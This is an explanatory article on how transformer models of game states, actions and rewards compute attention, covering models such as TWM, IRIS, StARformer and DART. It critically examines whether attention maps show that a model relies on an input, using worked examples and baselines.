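# Attention Maps as Evidence in Transformer Models of States, Actions and Rewards

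## How transformers model sequences of states, actions and rewards

A transformer is a neural network that reads a sequence of items, called tokens, and updates each one by averaging information from the others. The weights in that average, called attention weights, are numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and it became the standard architecture for language models. From 2021 on, researchers also trained transformers on whole records from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act from rewards. Each record lists what the agent saw, what it did and the rewards it received as one long sequence, which the transformer learns to continue. Some of these transformers choose the agent's next action, and others predict what happens next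 in a game.

An attention map plots the attention weights over the input tokens. Such maps take almost no extra computation, because the network computes the weights anyway, and they look like explanations. Vaswani and colleagues mentioned that attention could also make models more interpretable. Researchers who train transformers on games have often gone further and concluded that a model uses the inputs that receive high weight. Whether that follows depends equally on how the weights enter the computation and on what "uses" means.

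### A game as a sequence

In the Atari game Breakout, a player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. At each time step t, the game has a state s_t, which comprises everything that determines what can happen next: the ball's position and velocity, the paddle's position, and which bricks remain. The player, called the agent, picks an action a_t (move left, move right, serve the ball, or do nothing). The game then moves to a new state s_{t+1} and gives a reward r_t, which is positive when the ball breaks a brick and zero otherwise. The return from step t is the sum of the rewards from that step onward. A policy is the rule by which the agent picks its actions, and reinforcement learning aims to find a policy with a high expected return.

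The agent receives an observation, in this case an image of the screen, rather than the state itself. A single image of Breakout shows where the ball is but not which way it is going. Researchers call this partial observability, and the usual remedy is memory. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes a Markov policy, which depends only on the current state, from a general policy, which may depend on the whole history of states, actions and rewards. A model that predicts the game also needs memory. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) write in their survey, *World Models*, that such a model must infer a latent state from past observations and actions when it cannot see the true state. A latent state is a compact internal summary that ideally contains whatever matters for the future.

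In the textbook formulation, past rewards add nothing once the state is known, because the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. Past rewards might help when the agent observes only part of the state. In Breakout, for example, a reward one step ago means that the ball has just hit a brick and is probably on its way back down. But two successive frames would show the same thing, since the later one has a missing brick and a higher score. Reasoning alone therefore can't settle whether past rewards are useful to a model of Breakout.

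A transformer works on vectors, so states, actions and rewards must first be converted into vectors. A small learned layer can convert a low-dimensional input such as a joint angle or a reward. For game frames, designers use an image encoder and choose how many tokens represent each frame, which limits the detail an attention map can show. With sixteen tokens per frame, a map can single out a region of the screen, but with one token it can single out only the whole frame, not an object in it such as a ball. Attention by itself ignores order, so the network also needs information about each token's position in the sequence.

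### Inside an attention head

An attention head is the part of a transformer that computes attention weights. Suppose the network has just read the token for the current action in Breakout and must next predict the reward. Each token i has a vector x_i, which the head multiplies by each of three learned matrices to get a query q_i, a key k_i and a value vector v_i. Roughly, the query encodes what information is relevant to position i, the key encodes what information the position contains, for comparison with queries, and the value vector is the information passed to positions that attend to it.

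The head then compares the query of the current position with the key of every position j that it may attend to. The comparison is a dot product, divided by the square root of d, the length of the query and key vectors:

score_ij = q_i · k_j / √d

Vaswani and colleagues explain the division by noting that if the entries of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. With d = 64, the typical dot product is around 8 in size, and differences that large would put nearly all the weight on a single token and leave almost no gradient for training.

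Next comes the softmax function, which turns the scores into weights. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

α_ij = exp(score_ij) / Σ_k exp(score_ik)

Suppose an action token attends to only three tokens, with scores of 2 for the current frame, 1 for the action token itself and 0 for the previous reward. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head's output at this position is the weighted sum of the three value vectors, 0.67 times the frame's plus 0.24 times the action's plus 0.09 times the reward's. The frame's contribution to the output therefore depends on its value vector as well as its weight.

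Implementations do this for all positions at once. They stack the queries, keys and value vectors as the rows of three matrices Q, K and V and compute

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d + M)V

where the softmax runs along each row. The matrix M is the mask. In the models discussed here it is usually a causal mask, under which a position may attend only to itself and to earlier positions. M has the entry 0 where attention is allowed and −∞ where it is not, and since e to the power −∞ is 0, a blocked position gets a weight of exactly zero. An allowed position never does. However irrelevant a token may be, the softmax gives it some positive share.

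Each layer runs several attention heads in parallel, each with its own learned matrices. The original transformer had eight heads per layer, with queries and keys of length 64. The layer joins the heads' outputs end to end, multiplies them by another learned matrix, and adds the result to the old vector at each position. This addition is called a residual connection. A small feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately, and the layer adds that result too. Normalisation steps keep the numbers in range. The next layer starts from the updated vectors.

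Attention is the only part of a layer that moves information between positions. From the second layer on, the vector at the "reward" position therefore contains both the reward and information from the positions it attended to in earlier layers, which matters when interpreting attention maps.

### Policy models: the Decision Transformer

A policy model outputs the agent's next action. The best-known example is *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021), which treats offline reinforcement learning as a sequence prediction problem. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded games and cannot try things out for itself. A model that simply imitates these games will play only as well as the recorded players, so Chen and colleagues wanted a model that users could instruct to play well.

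To this end they replaced the rewards in the record with returns-to-go. The return-to-go at step t is the total reward that the player still collected from t until the end, which one can work out for any finished game. The sequence then reads

(R̂_1, s_1, a_1, R̂_2, s_2, a_2, …, R̂_T, s_T, a_T)

with three tokens per time step: return-to-go, state, action. The model receives the last K steps, hence 3K tokens. For Atari, Chen and colleagues set K to 30 (50 for Pong), which gives 90 or 150 tokens. A convolutional network encodes each screen as one token, and all three tokens of a step share a learned vector that marks the time. Training asks the model to predict the action a_t from the output at the state token s_t. At that position the causal mask allows the model to draw on the current return-to-go and everything earlier, but not on the action it has to predict.

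Returns can't be computed until a game is finished, so during play the user supplies a target. If the target is 50 points, the model picks an action that fits a player who goes on to score 50. If that action breaks a brick worth one point, the next return-to-go token is 49, and so on until the game ends.

The Decision Transformer has no reward tokens, but each reward is the difference between two successive returns-to-go, so a model that attends to both tokens could recover it by subtraction. High attention weight on an old return-to-go token does not show whether the model uses the target return, the reward or neither.

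### Dynamics models: the Trajectory Transformer and IRIS

A dynamics model predicts the next state and reward from past states and actions. *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem* (Janner, Li and Levine, 2021) introduced one called the Trajectory Transformer at about the same time as the Decision Transformer. Most of the paper's tasks involve simulated robots, whose states are lists of numbers such as joint angles and velocities. The Trajectory Transformer assigns each number to a bin and gives each dimension its own token. With N state dimensions, M action dimensions and one reward, a record of T steps becomes T(N + M + 1) tokens. For the hopper, a one-legged robot with 11 state and 3 action dimensions, that is 15 tokens per step.

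The network is small, with four layers of four heads each. Its tokens are each state dimension, then each action dimension, then the reward, and it learns to predict every token from all earlier ones, including past rewards. Because it predicts both states and actions, it can serve as a dynamics model and as a policy that imitates the recorded behaviour. To improve on that behaviour, Janner and colleagues use beam search, a method from language generation that extends many candidate sequences in parallel and keeps only the best few. They keep the sequences with the highest predicted reward so far plus predicted return-to-go, rather than the most probable ones as in language generation.

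Designers can give a model information about the future, despite the causal mask, by placing it early in the sequence. To make the robot reach a goal, Janner and colleagues moved the desired final state to the front of the sequence, where every later position can attend to it. The return-to-go token in the Decision Transformer works similarly, since it comes early but summarises the rewards that follow.

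Games with images need a different encoding. *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* (Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret, 2022) introduced IRIS, a world model, meaning a dynamics model together with the encoder that turns frames into its inputs. The encoder compresses each frame of 64 × 64 pixels into 16 tokens from a learned vocabulary of 512, one for each cell of a 4 × 4 grid over the screen. An action token follows, which makes 17 tokens per time step. The transformer has 10 layers with 4 heads each and reads up to 20 time steps, or 340 tokens. From these it predicts the reward, whether the episode ends, and the 16 tokens of the next frame, one after another. A decoder turns the predicted tokens back into an image.

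Micheli and colleagues train the agent entirely inside this simulation and use real play only to improve the world model. On the Atari 100k benchmark, which allows an agent 100,000 actions per game, or about two hours of human play, IRIS beat human scores in 10 of 26 games. The simulated games can be very accurate. In Pong, the world model started from two real frames, received the real actions and reproduced the ball's path and the change on the scoreboard after a point.

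IRIS predicts rewards but takes only frame and action tokens as input, so its attention maps cannot show weight on past rewards. It can evidently still predict that breaking a brick yields a reward. A separate network without attention selects the actions from the decoded images. The attention weights in IRIS therefore bear on how the model predicts the next frame, and only indirectly on why the agent takes a particular action, such as moving left.

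### The Transformer-based World Model

The Transformer-based World Model (TWM), published in 2023, was tested on the same benchmark but uses different tokens. Its developers took high attention on past rewards as confirmation that the model uses them, so the details of its input matter.

Where IRIS divides a frame into a grid, TWM compresses each observation into a single latent state z_t. This consists of 32 categorical variables, each of which takes one value from a fixed set. The encoder is a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to squeeze an image into a small code from which a decoder can rebuild it. The whole latent state enters the transformer as one token. The action gets another and the reward a third, so that a stretch of play reads

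z_1, a_1, r_1, z_2, a_2, r_2, …, z_16, a_16

The history covers 16 time steps. The last step has no reward token because the model must predict that reward. This gives 3 × 16 − 1 = 47 input tokens.

The transformer in TWM is a Transformer-XL with 10 layers and 4 heads of size 64 per layer. *Efficient Transformers* (2020), a survey, describes Transformer-XL as a variant that reuses stored vectors from earlier segments of a sequence and includes the relative distance between tokens in the attention weights. The scores in TWM therefore depend on both a token's content and how far back it is. With a causal mask and a window of 47 tokens, each head has 47 × 48 / 2 = 1,128 weights, and the 40 heads together have about 45,000. For the 340 tokens of IRIS, the total is above two million. Any map that fits on a page shows only a selection or an average of these weights.

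TWM makes its predictions at the position of the latest action, which is the first position where the mask allows attention to both the current state and the current action. Small output networks use the vector at that position to predict the reward r_t, whether the episode continues, and the next latent state z_{t+1}. This action token's row of attention weights is therefore the obvious one to plot to see which tokens the model attended to for a prediction.

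In imagined play, the model starts from a real observation. A separate policy network picks an action, and the transformer predicts a reward and the next latent state. Both predictions join the sequence as new tokens, and the process repeats. Reward tokens therefore hold real rewards from the game during training, but in imagined play they hold predictions that the model computed from tokens it had already read. A predicted reward may save the network some computation, and it may preserve information about steps that have since dropped out of the window, but it adds no new information from the game. If the model relies on reward tokens, a wrong prediction at one step can make later predictions wrong too.

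| Model | Tokens per time step | Past rewards in the input? | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | return-to-go, state, action | only as differences between returns-to-go | next action |
| Trajectory Transformer | one per state dimension, one per action dimension, reward | yes | next state, action and reward |
| IRIS | 16 for the frame, one for the action | no | next frame, reward, end of episode |
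| TWM | latent state, action, reward | yes | next latent state, reward, end of episode |

### Later models

TransDreamer preceded TWM and IRIS, and *DreamFormer* (2026) counts it among the earliest attempts at a transformer world model. It replaced the recurrent network in Dreamer, an established line of world models, with a transformer, and performed about as well as the version of Dreamer current at the time. STORM, a later design, encodes each frame as one token, as TWM does, and predicts the way IRIS does. DreamFormer extends the one-token encoding from Atari to robots with several high-resolution cameras.

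Other models keep many tokens per frame but try to reduce the computation they require or make them more informative. *Efficient World Models with Context-Aware Tokenization* (2024) presents a successor to IRIS whose tokens encode what has changed since the last frame. According to *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026), REM and its successor Simulus also predict frames token by token, and a successor to STORM adds representations of individual objects. The same paper notes that REM uses RetNet, a relative of the transformer. One variant in *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models* (2026) uses a block-causal mask, which lets all tokens of the same time step attend to each other. This variant can therefore predict a whole frame in parallel, though it still predicts the reward at the action token.

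Attention is still central to these models, although diffusion models, which generate the next frame by gradually removing noise, now compete with them. What a single token represents has changed, so a reader of attention maps has to check this for each model.

### What "the model uses this input" can mean

The claim that a transformer uses past rewards in Breakout could mean at least four things, which require different evidence.

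The weakest claim is that the input is available, meaning that the tokens contain the information and the mask allows the model to reach it. The design alone can be enough to check this. For example, TWM receives past rewards as tokens, while IRIS does not. Sometimes one must also check the encoder. Micheli and colleagues found that in the game Alien, their autoencoder often erased the player from the picture with 16 tokens per frame, but the player reappeared with 64. When the player is missing from the tokens, it makes no difference where the transformer attends.

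A stronger claim is that the model attends to the input, meaning that some head at some layer gives the token a substantial weight. An attention map records these weights. Since the softmax gives every allowed token a positive weight, the claim is always a matter of degree, and it is incomplete unless it specifies the head, the layer and the attending position.

A trained model relies on an input if changing that input's content changes its prediction, so testing for reliance requires changing the input. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, replaced the tokens of a Breakout frame one at a time in a trained IRIS model and measured how much the predictions changed. Replacing the token that covers the score and part of the bricks changed them most. The model was not retrained, so the result is about how this particular network uses its input.

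Finally, one may mean that the task needs the input, in that a model trained without it performs worse. This claim is more about the game and the training method than about any one network, and testing it requires training a new network. Chen and colleagues made such a comparison when they trained the Decision Transformer architecture without return-to-go tokens.

Attention to an input is sometimes evidence that the model relies on it, and reliance is sometimes evidence that the task needs it, but neither inference always holds. Suppose a model tracks the bricks through the reward tokens, although the frames show the same thing. Altering the rewards makes its predictions worse, so the model relies on them. If a new model trained without reward tokens learns to read the bricks from the frames and predicts equally well, the task does not need the rewards. A task may also need an input that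 a badly trained model ignores. Similarly, a head can give a token a large weight when the token's value vector contributes almost nothing, so a large weight does not establish reliance. A complete absence of attention does rule out reliance, because attention is the only route between positions. If a token got zero weight from every other position in every head of every layer, no prediction made elsewhere in the sequence could depend on it. With a softmax, this happens only through the mask.

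In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish between an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, and its faithfulness, which is how well it reflects the process that produced the model's output. An explanation can have either quality without the other. They give the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of it. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

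They conclude that human judgement of how good an explanation looks should play no part in deciding whether it is faithful. People who need the explanation don't already know how the model reasons, so they can only compare it with how they would have reasoned themselves. For example, an attention map with high weight on past rewards will seem plausible to anyone trained in reinforcement learning, because the agent's goal is to obtain rewards. It would seem just as plausible if the reward tokens had no influence on the prediction.

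Jacovi and Goldberg ask how faithful an explanation method is, for which models and on which inputs, rather than rejecting every explanation that fails somewhere. Any explanation simplifies, so a determined critic will always find an input on which it misleads. Six years later, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) uses the same definitions and the same graded view, and requires that a check on an explanation be able to refute it. One such check, for the claim that a world model uses past rewards in the sense of relying on them, is to feed the trained model different rewards, keep everything else the same, and see whether its predictions change.

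## What researchers have read from attention maps of game-playing models

In *Transformer-based World Models Are Happy With 100k Interactions*, Robine, Höftmann and colleagues (2023) drew their conclusion about past rewards from an attention map for Assault, a shooting game. The map covers one prediction in one imagined trajectory, with a column for each input token and a row for each layer of TWM. They computed it with attention rollout, which multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers to estimate how much information from each input token reaches a later layer. They adapted the method to the causal mask.

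Much of the attention weight goes to the current action and the last three states. Earlier states and rewards receive some, while earlier actions receive very little. Two of the past rewards are high, and both get high attention. Robine and colleagues write that this "confirms that the rewards in the input sequence are used by the world model". They hypothesize that these two rewards correspond to game events that help predict what happens next.

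The map shows that TWM attends to these two tokens, but not that it relies on them. Robine and colleagues retrained TWM without reward tokens in three games, but that experiment tests whether TWM needs reward tokens in a given game, not what this network did with them in Assault. An imagined trajectory is also an odd place to look for evidence that TWM uses rewards, because the two high rewards are TWM's own earlier predictions and not new information from the game.

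The appendix shows attention maps for several games, each averaged over many time steps. The maps differ between games, and Robine and colleagues conclude that games "require a different focus on modalities and time steps", where the modalities are states, actions and rewards. Averaging guards against picking an unusual time step, but each map shows only how a trained network distributes its attention, which doesn't establish that the game requires that pattern. Another network trained on the same game might distribute its attention differently and predict just as well. The paper reports scores from five training runs per game but doesn't compare the maps from different runs.

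Another TWM map shows a single time step in Freeway, a game in which the player crosses a busy road. The player has just hit a car and is being pushed back. Past states and rewards get more attention at this step than in the average Freeway map, and Robine and colleagues infer that the model has learned to handle collisions separately. Unlike the Assault map, this one comes with a comparison, but it compares one collision with an average, which doesn't show how much ordinary time steps vary. Comparing maps of twenty collisions with maps of twenty ordinary steps would be much more informative.

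The attention to rewards is puzzling. A player scores in Freeway only by reaching the far side, and TWM averages about 24 points per game, so the 15 past rewards in its window are probably all zero. These zeros could indicate that the player has not just completed a crossing. The model could also attend to the reward tokens because earlier layers stored information from other tokens at those positions. The current state is more obviously useful. Each observation in TWM stacks four successive frames, so a single state token can show that the player is touching a car and how both were moving.

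### The Trajectory Transformer and the Decision Transformer

Janner and colleagues plotted individual attention heads of the Trajectory Transformer while it predicted the motion of the hopper. They report two main patterns, illustrated by one head from the first layer and one from the third. In one head, predictions attend almost entirely to the preceding time step. They interpret this as a sign that the model has learned the Markov property, meaning that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The other head has a striped pattern because each state dimension, such as a joint angle, attends to the same dimension at several earlier steps. In this head, actions also attend more to past actions than to past states. This surprised them, because imitation learning usually treats an action as a function of states alone. They compare the pattern to a technique some planning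 algorithms use to smooth successive actions.

In the same paper, Janner and colleagues built a variant of the model that could look back only one time step, apparently training it that way from the start. It predicted the motion of a simulated humanoid about as well as the full model did. When they hid each state dimension with a probability of 50%, the longer history became more important. The striped head comes from a model of a different robot, so this result does not apply to it directly. But the experiment does show that a transformer can do without a long history on a task of this kind, even if its heads attend to one when it is available. The plot of the two heads omits the reward tokens, so it gives no evidence about past rewards.

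The attention map from Chen and colleagues is for a task called Key-to-Door. The agent starts in a room with a key, then enters an empty room and finally a room with a door. Reaching the door earns a reward only if the agent picked up the key. For this experiment, they modified the Decision Transformer to predict returns as well as actions, so the policy model also estimates how the episode will turn out. They let it predict the first return instead of giving it a target.

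The map superimposes the attention weights from all time steps of one successful episode, but Chen and colleagues do not state which layer or head the weights come from. High weights fall near the steps where the agent picks up the key and reaches the door. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has learned to associate states with rewards, which allows it to predict returns accurately. A map from a dynamics model in *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) similarly highlights the moment when the player in Montezuma's Revenge jumps from a platform towards a rope.

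A second Key-to-Door plot is better evidence of reliance. It shows the average predicted probability of a reward over the course of episodes with three kinds of outcome. This probability changes with the events of the episode, so the model must rely on something that distinguishes the episodes. But this information need not come directly from the tokens with high weight. An early layer may have copied the fact that the agent has the key into the tokens of the empty room, and the prediction may draw on those tokens.

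### Policy models in Atari and Doom

*StARformer* (Shang, Kahatapitiya and colleagues, 2021) cuts each frame into small patches and gives each patch its own token, so its attention maps can single out objects such as a ball. In one part of the policy model, a frame's patches, the previous action and the previous reward attend to one another within a single time step. Another part combines the results over time.

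Shang and colleagues plotted the weights between the action token and the image patches at several moments of a Breakout trajectory. In one head, high weights cover the paddle and extend farther in the direction of the action, such as to the right for "move right". In another head, high weights follow the ball, except when it is out of bounds, very close to the paddle or hard to distinguish from the bricks. The researchers write that the paddle pattern "validates" that the model captures spatial relations that matter for decisions. They also take the maps as a sign that the model has a basic understanding of Breakout.

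The action in these maps is one the agent has already taken, because the model groups each frame with the action before it. If the action token supplies the query, a "right" token and a "left" token have different queries, so we should expect their maps to differ. The difference shows that attention depends on the last action, but not which patches determine the next one.

The result for the ball could still be quite strong as a description. A frame of 84 × 84 pixels contains 144 patches of 7 × 7, and the ball covers only a few of them, so a head that attended to patches at random would rarely attend to the ball. Shang and colleagues do not count how often the head attends to it, which would allow a comparison with chance if the exceptions were defined in advance.

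In *Learning to Play Atari in a World of Tokens*, Agarwal, Andrews and Kahou (2024) introduced an agent called DART, which uses one transformer as its world model and another as its policy. Their attention maps come from the policy, which reads 18 tokens at each step: 16 for the current frame, one that gathers the information for choosing an action, and a memory token that carries over what the agent gathered at the previous step. For each of the six layers, they averaged the attention weights over all heads and over 20 randomly chosen observations from an episode.

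The memory token gets little attention in Amidar and more in Breakout, Krull and Private Eye. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the policy relies heavily on memory in games where the scene changes quickly, and less in games where a single frame contains everything the agent needs. The random sample makes these maps more trustworthy than a hand-picked example, at least as a description of the attention weights.

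They also masked the memory token in five games, but did not make clear whether they retrained the policy. The score fell by 10% in Amidar, 14% in Kung Fu Master and 21% in Seaquest. It fell by only 2% in Boxing and rose by 3% in Road Runner. Amidar is the only game with both a map and a masked score. Breakout, Krull and Private Eye have maps but no masked scores, so one cannot check whether masking lowers the score most in games with high attention to memory.

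Other papers on policy models contain similar readings:

- *Transformer in Transformer as Backbone for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents raw attention weights over the patches of a frame and over time, and concludes that the model captures important spatial and temporal information.
- *Action Q-Transformer* (2023) uses maps to explain an agent's decisions in Breakout and Seaquest, a submarine game. Its Seaquest examples concern attention to fish and to the gauge for the remaining oxygen.
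- Moodley, Thambi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-State-Action Tokenisation in Decision Transformers for Multi-Discrete Action Spaces*, studied a Decision Transformer in ViZDoom, a shooting game in which the agent can do several things at once, such as turning and attacking. Their version, M-SAT, has a separate token for each of these component actions. In several heads, they saw attention patterns from which they infer that states in which the agent attacks influence the attack action. As the agent turned a corner, some heads attended to a set of earlier turning actions.

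### An agent that sees only through attention

In *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (2019), Mott, Zoran and colleagues tried to make attention maps more reliable by changing the agent's design. Their agent is a policy model but not a transformer. A convolutional network with a recurrent layer turns the screen into a 27 × 20 grid, with a key and a value vector at each location. A second recurrent network produces four queries per step, and each query yields a sum of the value vectors, weighted by a softmax as in a transformer. The part of the agent that selects actions receives visual information only through these four sums.

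In most games, the high weights cover the player, enemies, power-ups and the score. Some of the patterns look like strategies. In Ms. Pac-Man and Alien, attention runs along the paths ahead of the player, which Mott and colleagues describe as scanning possible routes for enemies. In Breakout, attention first spreads over the area around the ball and then narrows to a point on its path. Once the ball crosses that point, the agent moves towards it. Mott and colleagues call such points trip wires and report similar ones in Space Invaders, where the agent dodges when a bullet crosses one.

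They recognised that the attention might accompany the actions without influencing them. To test this, they added a fish to the image in Seaquest, but not to the game itself. The fish came from the left at the start of the episode, which never happened in training. The agent attended to the fish, moved towards it, fired and turned away. When the fish did not disappear, the agent turned back and fired again.

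Mott and colleagues added only the fish, so the experiment is good evidence that the agent relies on the fish in the image. It is weaker evidence that the map shows where the agent's information comes from. Information about the fish had to pass through the attention sums, but it did not necessarily come from the fish's location. The convolutional layers mix neighbouring pixels, and the recurrent layer adds information from earlier frames, so the value vector at one location can contain information about another.

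Mott and colleagues checked the maps in two other ways, both without retraining. First, they blurred each small spot of the screen in turn and measured how much the policy changed. In a Ms. Pac-Man example, the spots where blurring changed the policy most lay where one of the heads attended. The spots that mattered for the agent's estimate of future reward lay where a different head attended. Second, they set every weight below a tenth of the highest weight in its map to zero. Scores in four games stayed roughly the same, which suggests that the agents did not depend on the many faintly attended locations. This check does not show which of the strongly attended locations the agents used. Mott and colleagues caution that the maps may not fully explain how the agent decides.

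### Descriptions, reliance and strategy

Some of these readings only describe the attention weights. For example, past actions get little attention in the Assault map, and the attention of a StARformer head follows the ball. Such a description can be wrong if the example is unusual, but a larger sample of maps is enough to check it.

A larger sample does not help test whether a model relies on what it attends to, such as whether TWM uses past rewards or DART's policy relies on its memory token in Breakout. Even if high rewards got high attention in every trajectory, later layers might cancel their contribution. Testing for reliance requires an intervention, such as adding the fish.

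Claims about strategy go further, because they attribute a general rule to the model. If an agent has set a trip wire in Breakout, it should move when the ball crosses that point and stay still otherwise. One could test this by editing the ball's position in the image, much like adding a fish. Mott and colleagues report the trip wires as a regularity they observed during play, which is weaker evidence because the ball's approach might cause both the attention to narrow and the paddle to move.

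Janner and colleagues read the Markov property from one head. This is a strong claim because it implies that nothing before the current step matters, and a single head cannot show that. Other heads may bring in older information, and the striped head in the same network attends to several earlier steps. Similarly, more attention to the past during one Freeway collision is weak evidence for a separate collision mechanism, because the same mechanism could produce different weights when the input is different.

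### Examples, baselines and flexible readings

Most of the maps cover only a few moments of play.

| Model | Type | Computation | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| TWM, Assault | dynamics | rollout | one prediction in an imagined trajectory |
| TWM, averages | dynamics | rollout, then average | many time steps per game |
| TWM, Freeway | dynamics | rollout | one collision |
| Trajectory Transformer | dynamics and policy | two single heads | hopper predictions |
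| Decision Transformer variant | policy, also predicts returns | weights from all time steps superimposed | one successful episode |
| StARformer | policy | single heads | moments of play in Breakout |
| DART | policy | average over heads, by layer | 20 random observations per game |
| M-SAT | policy | single heads | evaluation episodes in two scenarios |
| Attention agent of Mott and colleagues | policy | single heads | selected frames and videos |

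Selected attention maps can illustrate a pattern, but the selection can also create it. The part of StARformer that processes image patches has six layers with four heads each, which gives 24 chances to find a head whose map matches an object in the game. *Action Q-Transformer* shows maps for 4 of the 18 actions in Seaquest. In each game, its maps come from the highest-scoring version of the model, so readers cannot tell whether worse agents have different maps. If a bad agent also attends to the fish and the oxygen gauge, attention to them does not explain why the good agent plays well.

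The Key-to-Door map has a similar gap. If the model tracks the key, its map should presumably be different in an episode where the agent walks past the key without picking it up. If the map still peaked at the same early steps, the peak would depend more on the time step or the room than on the key.

An attention weight is also hard to interpret without a baseline. With uniform attention, each of TWM's 47 tokens would get about 2%, and each of the 18 tokens in DART's policy about 6%. An average weight of 6% on DART's memory token would therefore be unremarkable, while 6% on a single reward in TWM would be about three times the uniform share.

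For maps that combine several time steps, even the uniform baseline is uneven, because the causal mask lets early tokens receive attention from more positions than late ones. If position i spreads its attention evenly over itself and the i − 1 positions before it, token j collects a total of

1/j + 1/(j + 1) + … + 1/T

from a sequence of T tokens. For T = 30, the first token collects 3.99, the fifteenth 0.74 and the last 0.03. The agent in Key-to-Door finds the key early in the episode, so a map that adds up the weights would favour the key even if the model had learned nothing. The peak at the door is more impressive in this respect, since it comes at the end.

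An untrained network would also be a useful baseline, for example for the Assault map. In TWM, a linear layer converts a reward r into the vector r·u + b, with parameters u and b. If one ignores position and normalisation, a reward token's score in the first layer is then c·r + c₀, where c and c₀ depend on the head and the query. A reward of 1 gets about e^c times the weight of a reward of 0. In an untrained network c is random. If c has a normal distribution across heads with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, half of the heads give the higher reward less weight, but the increases in the other half are larger, so the average of e^c is e^0.5, or about 1.65. Averaged over heads, a reward of 1 would then get about 65% more weight than a reward of 0 before any training. The real effect in TWM could be much smaller. A map from an untrained copy would reveal it, but Robine and colleagues don't show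 one.

Some readings would have fitted almost any map. *Transformer in Transformer as Backbone for Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains low weights in the middle of the screen by saying that this region is mostly background and may have little influence on the game. High weights there could have been explained by the objects that pass through it. In DART's case, Agarwal and colleagues first list Private Eye among the games with fast-moving objects, and later give following clues as a reason why memory matters. Both may be true, but for a game with slow objects and no clues, one could have cited long-term planning instead. For TWM, little attention to the two high rewards would have been just as easy to explain, since the states might already contain the same information.

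An interpretation of attention maps is informative when it rules out some possible results before anyone looks at the maps. For example, a researcher could first rank games by how much a single frame reveals, then predict that attention to memory will follow that ranking.

### Maps as a source of hypotheses

Attention maps are still useful for deciding what to test. Changing every pair of TWM's input tokens would take 1,081 experiments for a single prediction. The Assault map gives a reason to start with the two high rewards. The fish experiment began similarly. Mott and colleagues saw that attention followed enemies and designed an intervention to test whether this influenced the agent's actions.

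Unexpected patterns are especially valuable. The Trajectory Transformer's action predictions attend more to past actions than to past states, which few people would have guessed, so nobody can accuse Janner and colleagues of seeing what they expected to see. The pattern also suggests a specific experiment in which researchers alter the past actions but not the states. If the predicted actions change a lot, the model relies on the past actions themselves. An obvious pattern, such as attention to the ball in Breakout, suggests an experiment that researchers would probably have thought of anyway.

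An attention map can also highlight the wrong tokens, so tests should include some tokens with low weights. In the Assault example, one could change the two high rewards in one run and, by the same amount, two ordinary rewards at similar distances in another. If both changes affect the prediction equally, the attention weights were a poor guide to what the model relies on.

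## What one attention weight measures

An attention weight can be a poor guide to reliance because a token's contribution to a head's output also depends on its value vector. Let x_j be the vector of token j as it enters the layer, W_V the matrix that produces the value vectors, and W_O the head's own block of the layer's output matrix. The head then adds this vector at position i:

o_i = Σ_j α_ij W_O W_V x_j = Σ_j α_ij y_j

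The transformed value vector of token j is y_j = W_O W_V x_j. The token contributes α_ij y_j, whose size is α_ij‖y_j‖, where ‖y_j‖ is the length of y_j. An attention map shows α_ij but not y_j.

### A worked example

Suppose a head in a dynamics model attends to a state, an action and a reward, and that vectors have only two entries.

| Token | Weight | Transformed value vector | Contribution | Size |
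|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 0.2 | (3, 0) | (0.6, 0) | 0.6 |
| Action | 0.3 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.3) | 0.3 |
| Reward | 0.5 | (0.1, 0) | (0.05, 0) | 0.05 |

The reward has the largest weight but the smallest effect on the sum, which is (0.65, 0.3). The state contributes twelve times as much as the reward with less than half the weight. Ranking the three tokens by attention weight reverses their order by contribution.

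This ranking of effects assumes that the weights stay fixed. If a researcher sets the reward's transformed vector to zero, the output changes by only 0.05. But if the researcher deletes the reward token altogether, the softmax hands its weight to the other two tokens. The state then gets 0.4 and the action 0.6, and the output jumps to (1.2, 0.6), a change of 0.63. Deleting the state changes the output by 0.59, and deleting the action changes it by 0.41. By this test the reward matters most, although its own vector adds next to nothing. In general, deleting token j changes the output by

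α_ij / (1 − α_ij) × ‖o_i − y_j‖

so an ablation result is hard to interpret unless the researchers say which of the two things they did.

Neither ablation quite measures reliance, which concerns what happens when the content of the reward changes. TWM represents a reward r by the vector r·u + b, so, ignoring normalisation, the reward token's transformed value vector in the first layer is r·Wu + Wb, where W = W_O W_V. The term Wb is the same for every reward. If it makes up nearly all of the vector, the reward token can make a large contribution that hardly depends on whether the reward was 0 or 1. The reward could then influence the head's output only through the attention weights, which can change because a different reward has a different key.

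### What a low weight rules out

A low weight supports a firmer conclusion than a high one. If a token has weight 0.01, its direct contribution through that head is at most 0.01 times the length of its transformed vector. This limit holds whichever direction later layers respond to. In the example above, such a token would need a vector of length 60 to match the state's contribution.

Turning a whole attention map into upper bounds requires a cap on the length of each y_j. Many transformers normalise each vector before the attention step, which gives a vector with D entries a length of √D before a learned rescaling. The length of y_j is then at most √D times the largest factor by which the rescaling and W_O W_V together can stretch a vector. A researcher can compute this factor once for each head from the trained network.

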